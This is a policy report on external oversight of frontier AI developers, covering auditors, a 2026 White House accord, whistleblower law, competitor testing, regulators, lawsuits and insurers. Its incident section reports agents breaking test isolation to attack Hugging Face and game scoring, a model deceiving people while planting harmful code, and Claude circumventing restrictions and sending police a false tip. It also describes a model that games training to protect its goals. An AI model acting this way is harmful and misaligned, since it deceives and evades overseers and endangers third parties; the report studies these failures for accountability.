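Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

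The experiment is unusually good evidence that an auditor's incentives can change both the auditor's report and the company's behaviour. But the researchers changed several things at once, so they could not fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecking. Adopting only one of these changes might have a smaller effect.

AI audits also differ from Gujarat's pollution audits. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two AI experts may disagree about what a test shows. With only a few qualified evaluators and about half a dozen large developers, random assignment would offer little choice and might send an evaluator to a developer whose safeguards it had helped design. Gujarat's plants also knew that a regulator with the power to punish them would read the reports, and an honest AI audit may change much less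 if nobody can act on it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the White House made outside auditors part of its policy when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among them.

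Under the two-page document, each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December.

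| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines make some compliance easy to check, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess.

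Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might even assess controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism fits the Gujarat evidence. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the same industry, adds that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them with poor work.

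The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord's four commitments do not include publishing it. The White House did not announce any way to enforce the commitments. Duball reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A developer that broke its promise would therefore face criticism but no set penalty, unless a regulator or court found another reason to act. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Illinois has already done this in part by requiring yearly audits from 2028.

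Some companies do more than the minimum. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

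More than 100 researchers and others had proposed stricter conditions in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full control of what they write, disclose the terms of their access, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each developer to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Under another of the conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture may find this hard to meet, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would receive training on Claude.

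METR is a better fit, but Anthropic still chooses whom to invite. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. One sign that it does would be Anthropic renewing an evaluator's access after a damaging report. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, which may make employees at other companies more careful about what they tell evaluators.

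### Three incidents in 2026

Three incidents in the summer of 2026 show how outsiders learned about serious failures. One was a break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could hack. The break-in was public by 23 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody could have discovered this by using OpenAI's public products. It also affects the remedy, because restricting access to a test's answers will not stop agents that are trying to learn how the scoring works.

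Also in July, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived people in the process. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much better they would behave outside a test.

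Anthropic assessed the incident itself and called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The outside tester revealed a fault in a developer's model but also put a stranger at risk.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case in July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

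| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Test of Mythos 5 | Claude on real websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | OpenAI | The AI Security Institute and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Time taken | Public the same month, with METR's findings in August | About three months to the detailed findings | About two months for the police tip |
| Who investigated | OpenAI and METR | The institute, which had run the test, and Anthropic | Anthropic |
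| What followed | Lawsuits and a bill in Congress | Further tests of newer models | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

In all three cases, much of what the public knows came from an organisation that was running the model. Outsiders can hold evidence of a failure without recognising it. The Philadelphia police, for example, had the false tip for two months but had no way of knowing that an AI system had written it.

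Only the Hugging Face case combined an outside investigation with legal consequences. Duball reported that a law firm and the civil society group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought a class action against OpenAI under California's computer crime law. California also sued in November. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with its own records, which may partly explain the difference. The harm was also more serious than a tip that the police ignored.

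These cases are a poor guide to which developer is safest. Anthropic scored highest in the 2025 comparison of safety frameworks, yet its models were involved in two of the three incidents. It may have had more failures than its competitors, or it may have searched harder and reported more. Meta also disclosed an incident in which a model got beyond its test environment. A company that never looked for failures would have none to disclose, so critics who just count incidents could discourage companies from looking. An auditor could check whether a company that reports nothing has a reliable way of detecting failures.

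### What a licensing body might have seen earlier

No licensing body with inspection powers existed in 2026, so we can only infer what one might have noticed. It would have had the best chance of noticing problems at OpenAI. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the break-in and that the company ignored them. An inspector who visited every three months and could read internal documents would probably have come at least once between the warnings and the break-in. A licensing condition requiring developers to prove that their test systems are isolated might also have revealed that the agents could communicate.

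An inspector would have needed to know what to look for. At a company with thousands of experiments, the relevant emails might have looked routine until the attack. Officials also had the legal power to ask the right questions about the Boeing 737 MAX, but they approved it with a dangerous flaw.

The British test would probably have gone ahead under a licensing system. The institute had deliberately turned the safeguards off to see what the model could do without them, and a licensing agency would need to run similar tests. The agency would have to isolate its tests at least as carefully as it required developers to isolate theirs, and an outside body should be able to check that it had.

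Claude's actions on websites show the limits of inspecting by sample. Suppose that one test run in 100,000 includes an unintended action on a real website. An inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The company can have software search every run, so an inspector would do better to plant a few known failures in the records and check whether the software finds them. A legal time limit for reporting incidents would not have been enough. It normally starts when the developer discovers the problem, so a developer does not have to report a false tip it has not noticed.

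A capable auditor could plant the same failures or read the same emails, but only as long as the company allowed it. Larkfield could end an evaluator's access after an awkward question, but it would risk losing its licence if it turned away an inspector.

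## Oversight by employees and competitors

Larkfield can turn away an outside evaluator, but it needs employees to build a model and would struggle to keep competitors from trying its products. Both groups understand the technology and sometimes have reasons to speak up. Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often people in their position expose wrongdoing.

### Who reveals corporate fraud

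Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, after removing weak ones, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. In 64 cases it was the company's own managers or board. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

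| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 13.2% |
| The press | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% |
| Law firms | 3.3% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% |

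These figures support distributed oversight, since every group exposed less than a fifth of the frauds. The SEC and the industry regulators together exposed about 20%. The employees' share may be too low, because some journalists and analysts could have had a secret source inside the company.

Dyck and colleagues found that people were more likely to expose a fraud if they had inside information or stood to gain from speaking. A federal law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Auditors had a reason to stay silent. Half of those who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

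The percentages themselves do not apply to AI. A fraud is illegal, has already happened and leaves traces in the accounts, so analysts and short sellers can find it. A warning about an AI model is often a prediction about something lawful, and two good engineers may disagree about it. Many frauds also collapse eventually when the money runs out, whereas the first public sign of a dangerous model could be a disaster. And the study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many each group missed.

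### From noticing a danger to reporting it

Suppose a Larkfield engineer notices that a supposedly isolated test system can reach the internet. She tells her manager, who says fixing it would delay the release. She can then go to the company's board, a government agency or a reporter, but this works only if one of them believes her, checks the facts and has enough power to make Larkfield act.

A confidentiality agreement can stop an employee from raising concerns. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter about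 such agreements. The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The engineer may also lose her job. In the fraud cases that employees exposed, 45% of the whistleblowers stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Staying anonymous is hard in AI safety work because few people may have seen a particular test result, perhaps only six at Larkfield.

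Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell from the timing alone who is right.

Some employees resign before speaking out, and their departure can have political consequences even if no law protects them. Sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill under negotiation in the Senate. But an employee who leaves stops seeing new evidence, and the company loses someone who was willing to object.

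### Legal protection in California and in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers and requires the developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report is true. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

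Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter. An employee who sues has less to prove, because once she shows that her report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

The protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a Larkfield salesperson who learned of a dangerous flaw would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of suspected violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify. The list of protected reports does not include telling a journalist.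 A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and an engineer who has seen only one part of a system may struggle to judge whether a fault is that serious.

No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger involves neither a broken law nor a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment would also cover contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section.

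All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in late August, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. A federal law could also reduce the whistleblower protections Californians already have under SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its effect on those protections would depend on the final wording.

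Job protection may not be enough to get employees to report wrongdoing. Congress gave employees of listed companies new protection in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and the share of frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues had only a short period to study after the change, and auditors became much more active at the same time, which would reduce everyone else's share. Still, the contrast with health care suggests that money motivates employees more than protection does. SB 53 offers no reward. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, so a reward of 15% to 30% of the fine would be at most $150,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

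### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

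OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public statement on 9 October, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

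The researchers gave their account the day before in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to The Information about models that are harder to monitor, and each of them describes a different situation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way.
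- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. After opening a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and notice if it plans something harmful. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

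OpenAI has not disclosed which rules each person broke, what information was involved or what its investigation found. The letter does not reproduce the messages to METR or the material that Balesni shared. It also mentions rumours about a memo to the board, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them. Employers often keep personnel matters private, and dismissed employees have a reason to present their conduct favourably. Both accounts could be largely true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while believing that the job requires it, especially if the rule is new or unclear.

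SB 53 might not protect the three researchers even if their account is entirely accurate. The law covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but METR is a private non-profit. The researchers also describe what they did as ordinary work and do not mention a whistleblower report. Employees who answer an evaluator's questions therefore need a different safeguard, such as a written agreement on what they may tell the evaluator. The letter asks OpenAI to set clear rules of this kind and to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's.

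Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but part of his argument holds whichever side is right. The White House accord relies on internal safety teams and on evaluators those teams can talk to, and nobody outside OpenAI can currently check whether it had a good reason to dismiss three such people.

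The researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. There is no measurement of this, but even a small change in people's willingness could matter. Suppose 200 people at Larkfield know about a serious flaw, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it outside the company. The chance that nobody does is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If a controversial dismissal halved each person's chance of talking to 0.5%, the chance that nobody would talk would rise to about 37%. The effect could be larger because real employees watch what their colleagues do, but anger at the dismissal could also make some of them more willing to talk.

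### Competitors testing each other's models

Competitors have the skills and computing power to test a model thoroughly, and they don't depend on its developer for their income. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI otherwise used Claude through a public paid API, so it could see how the models behaved but not examine their parameters.

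In one test, OpenAI gave a model a secret password and tried to trick it into revealing the password, for instance by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on the main version. In another example, Opus 4 recognised the trick and said it would not reveal the password, but its explanation revealed it.

The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often but made up more of their answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

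VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked more worrying than either Claude model and were more willing to help with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that every model except o3 was to some degree too eager to please its users.

Both companies published results that favoured the other, which is some evidence that the exercise was honest. But the exercise could not show which company's models were safer. OpenAI warned that the tests were deliberately difficult and did not measure how often models misbehave in real use. One set of prompts came from people who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. The results also came about three weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-5,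 which Anthropic had not tested. Both companies took part voluntarily, and neither could make the other fix anything.

Competitors can also help one another without publishing a verdict. If Larkfield blocks a criminal who has found a way past its safeguards, the criminal may try the same method on Fenwick's model, so a quick warning protects both companies' customers. Several large developers exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies can publish their testing methods too. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. A small developer or a university could use Petri instead of building its own tool.

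Competitors also have a commercial reason to expose false claims. In February 2025, OpenAI employees objected to an xAI chart that showed Grok 3 beating an OpenAI model at mathematics. The chart left out the score the OpenAI model got when it answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Readers learned to be more careful with both companies' figures.

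In the most consequential case so far, Amazon researchers found a bypass that, according to Anthropic, led the government to restrict Fable 5. Amazon sells its own AI models and also invests in Anthropic.

### What outsiders can learn from open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, competitors and researchers can study the model without asking permission. They can examine its internal activity, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and repeat one another's experiments. They can also read all of its written reasoning, whereas companies with closed models often show customers only a summary.

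Suppose an open-weight model sometimes reasoned about how its answers during training would shape later versions, and chose answers that would protect its present goals. If those goals were bad, training might fail to correct them. Researchers who read the model's full reasoning could notice what it was doing, but a customer who saw only the final answers probably never would.

The developer cannot take this access back, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep and copy them. If researchers find a flaw like the Fable bypass in an open-weight model, its developer can publish a corrected version, but criminals can keep using the old one. Retraining that removes a model's refusals is as useful to criminals as to researchers. Permanence does help oversight in one way, because a developer cannot alter or withdraw the evidence after an embarrassing finding.

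### Racing, exaggeration and silence

Competition can worsen the problems that competitors are supposed to expose. If Larkfield delays a release to repair its safeguards, Fenwick may take its customers. The dismissed OpenAI researchers describe a similar pressure on model design. They want an industry-wide limit on models whose reasoning people can't monitor, because a company that avoided such models on its own might fall behind.

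A competitor can also exaggerate. Fenwick could try a thousand attacks on Larkfield's model and publish only the three that worked, or choose a test that its own model happens to pass. Publishing the full test, including the failed attempts, would let others check the result. If a competitor doesn't publish this, a regulator should investigate the complaint but wait for its own findings before acting.

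Companies may also stay quiet about each other. Clients and competitors together exposed only seven of the 152 frauds, though most competitors could not see the other company's accounts. Fenwick may know that its own safeguards have the same flaw as Larkfield's, or fear that a scandal would bring stricter rules for everyone.

There is good evidence that an actual agreement is easier to keep among a few companies. In *Two are few and four are many*, a set of laboratory experiments from 2004, Huck, Normann and Oechssler had people play competing firms. Pairs sometimes held back output and kept prices high, groups of three generally did not, and groups of four or five never did. Real companies can talk to each other, which makes an agreement easier.

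A European case is more closely related to safety. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, and the European Commission found that they had avoided competing to do so. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, under a policy that exempts the first cartel member to confess from fines.

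None of this evidence concerns licensed AI developers, because no group of them has existed long enough to study. It supports the claim that a smaller group of companies can keep silent more easily, but a licence would have this effect only if it reduced the number of companies, and the frontier already has only three leading ones. A licence could instead make silence harder if it required each holder to report serious flaws it found in others' models and, like the European policy, treated the first to confess leniently. Competition authorities would still have to tell harmful agreements from useful ones, because Balesni's proposed limit on unmonitorable models would also require competitors to agree on what not to build.

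## Oversight by several regulators and the courts

Employees and competitors can expose a danger at a developer, but only regulators and courts can fine the company or order it to change. They can also demand internal documents that universities and journalists do not usually see. None of this requires a licensing system, because officials can collect reports, investigate accidents or sue without deciding who may develop AI.

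### State laws and European rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The table compares the EU rules with California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

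| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus the audit report with redactions | A summary of the training data |
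| What they report, and how fast | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Serious incidents "without undue delay", for models with systemic risk |
| Audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Not required, but officials can appoint experts to evaluate a model |
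| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

Under the state laws, a large developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks and must then follow it. The state attorney general can enforce these commitments, which used to be voluntary. But the developer still chooses what to commit to, and the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks would leave little to enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

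The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A case in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and took place during a hacking test. A state could argue that the exception for tests didn't apply because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, but it would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and raised the risk of catastrophe.

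The public will learn little from the reports that developers do file, because all three states exempt these reports from public records laws. Officials will instead publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

New York and Illinois have a registration rule that resembles licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and people officials can contact. The developer must also pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. However, neither law lets officials refuse a complete statement because they think a model is dangerous. A company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

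Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. In the version that the state Senate passed, the auditor must have experts in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's failed system. The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

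Legislators weakened some of these rules. New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Before passing SB 53, California dropped a plan to require audits starting in 2030. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

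The European rules rely less on public disclosure and more on reporting to officials. A provider has to keep technical documents that the European Commission can demand, and give information to companies that build products on its model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and protect it against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Under the code, for instance, a developer should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

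### Fines and the power to restrict a model

A penalty of $1 million is 0.01% of $10 billion in annual revenue:

$1 million / $10 billion = 0.0001 = 0.01%

A company of that size takes in about $190 million a week, or $1 million about every 53 minutes. Suppose Larkfield has promised in its framework to repair a certain kind of flaw before any release, and the repair would take a week. Even if the delay cost Larkfield only a tenth of that week's revenue, it would lose $19 million by keeping its promise. If it broke the promise, it might not be caught, and it would lose at most $1 million if it was.

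The next table compares the possible consequences for Larkfield. It assumes that Europe supplies a fifth of the company's revenue.

| Consequence | Cost | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine in California, or for a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.01% |
| Maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.03% |
| New York's original maximum for a later violation | $30 million | 0.3% |
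| Maximum European fine | $300 million | 3% |
| Three months without European sales | $500 million | 5% |
| A year without permission to sell anywhere | $10 billion | 100% |

The European Commission can impose something like what the fifth row describes. Where necessary, it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Because this power applies to models already on the market, the Commission could threaten a company with a serious loss without choosing who may enter the market.

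State fines may still have some effect. They apply to each violation, so a company that ignored many duties could owe far more than $1 million. An official finding that Larkfield broke its own safety rules would also help a customer negotiating a contract or a victim preparing a lawsuit. The fines would do little to deter Larkfield unless they prompted others to act.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

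The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries and doesn't need a special AI law to do so. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

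Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The agency was still gathering evidence at that point, and a subpoena does not mean a company has done anything wrong.

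A deception case depends on comparing what a company told the public with what it knew. A company that has published nothing is harder to accuse, so the state laws should make such cases easier by requiring developers to publish statements about their safety practices. If Larkfield announces that its test systems cannot reach the internet, and its emails show that its engineers knew otherwise, the FTC has both the public claim and evidence that the company knew it was false.

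The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating it. The FTC can therefore impose a much larger penalty than the state AI laws allow, but Facebook's came seven years after the order and only after a second round of misconduct.

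### Lawsuits by the states

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

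California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state calls the break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". In early December, all of these government cases were at an early stage, with California's less than three weeks old and the eight states' suits less than two months old.

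The two sets of cases raise different problems of proof. A person who harmed himself after talking to ChatGPT may have had many other troubles, so the states will have to separate the chatbot's influence from theirs. In the Hugging Face case, there is little doubt about who carried out the attack, so the dispute will probably be about what OpenAI should have expected and what precautions were reasonable. The warnings that OpenAI's staff reportedly gave months earlier could matter a great deal to that dispute.

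Lawsuits can also narrow the information gap, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal documents. American states used this power against the tobacco industry in the 1990s. Their suits brought out millions of pages showing what the companies had known about smoking, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement came only four years after the first state sued, but more than thirty years after the Surgeon General warned that smoking causes cancer, and people kept dying from smoking throughout that time.

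AI developers replace their models every few months, so a court may rule on a model that nobody uses any longer, though the ruling could still set a standard of care for later models. Liability works less well for catastrophes. If a developer worth $5 billion causes $100 billion in damage, it can pay for at most 5% of the damage, and its owners lose no more than if it had caused $5 billion.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to recover damages from developers. On the same day in October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks. Easier lawsuits would help people who can trace their injuries to a model, but they would not give Larkfield more money.

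### Insurers as overseers

A company that fears lawsuits may buy insurance, which gives the insurer a reason to watch it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if one exploded. A company insuring AI developers could likewise inspect Larkfield's test systems, demand repairs as a condition of cover, or charge careful developers less.

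Suppose Larkfield wants $500 million of cover and has a 2% chance each year of a claim for the whole amount. The insurer expects to pay out $10 million a year on average and must charge at least that. If better isolation of the test systems would halve the risk, the premium could fall by $5 million a year. Larkfield would then save money by installing it if it cost less than that, and no official would have to decide whether the measure is worthwhile.

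This works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. Boiler insurers had many explosions to study, but an AI insurer has only a handful of serious incidents, involving models that have since changed, so its 2% would be close to a guess. An insurer that paid for its own research would also struggle to stop competitors from copying the resulting standards. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often do less to reduce risk than their supporters think.

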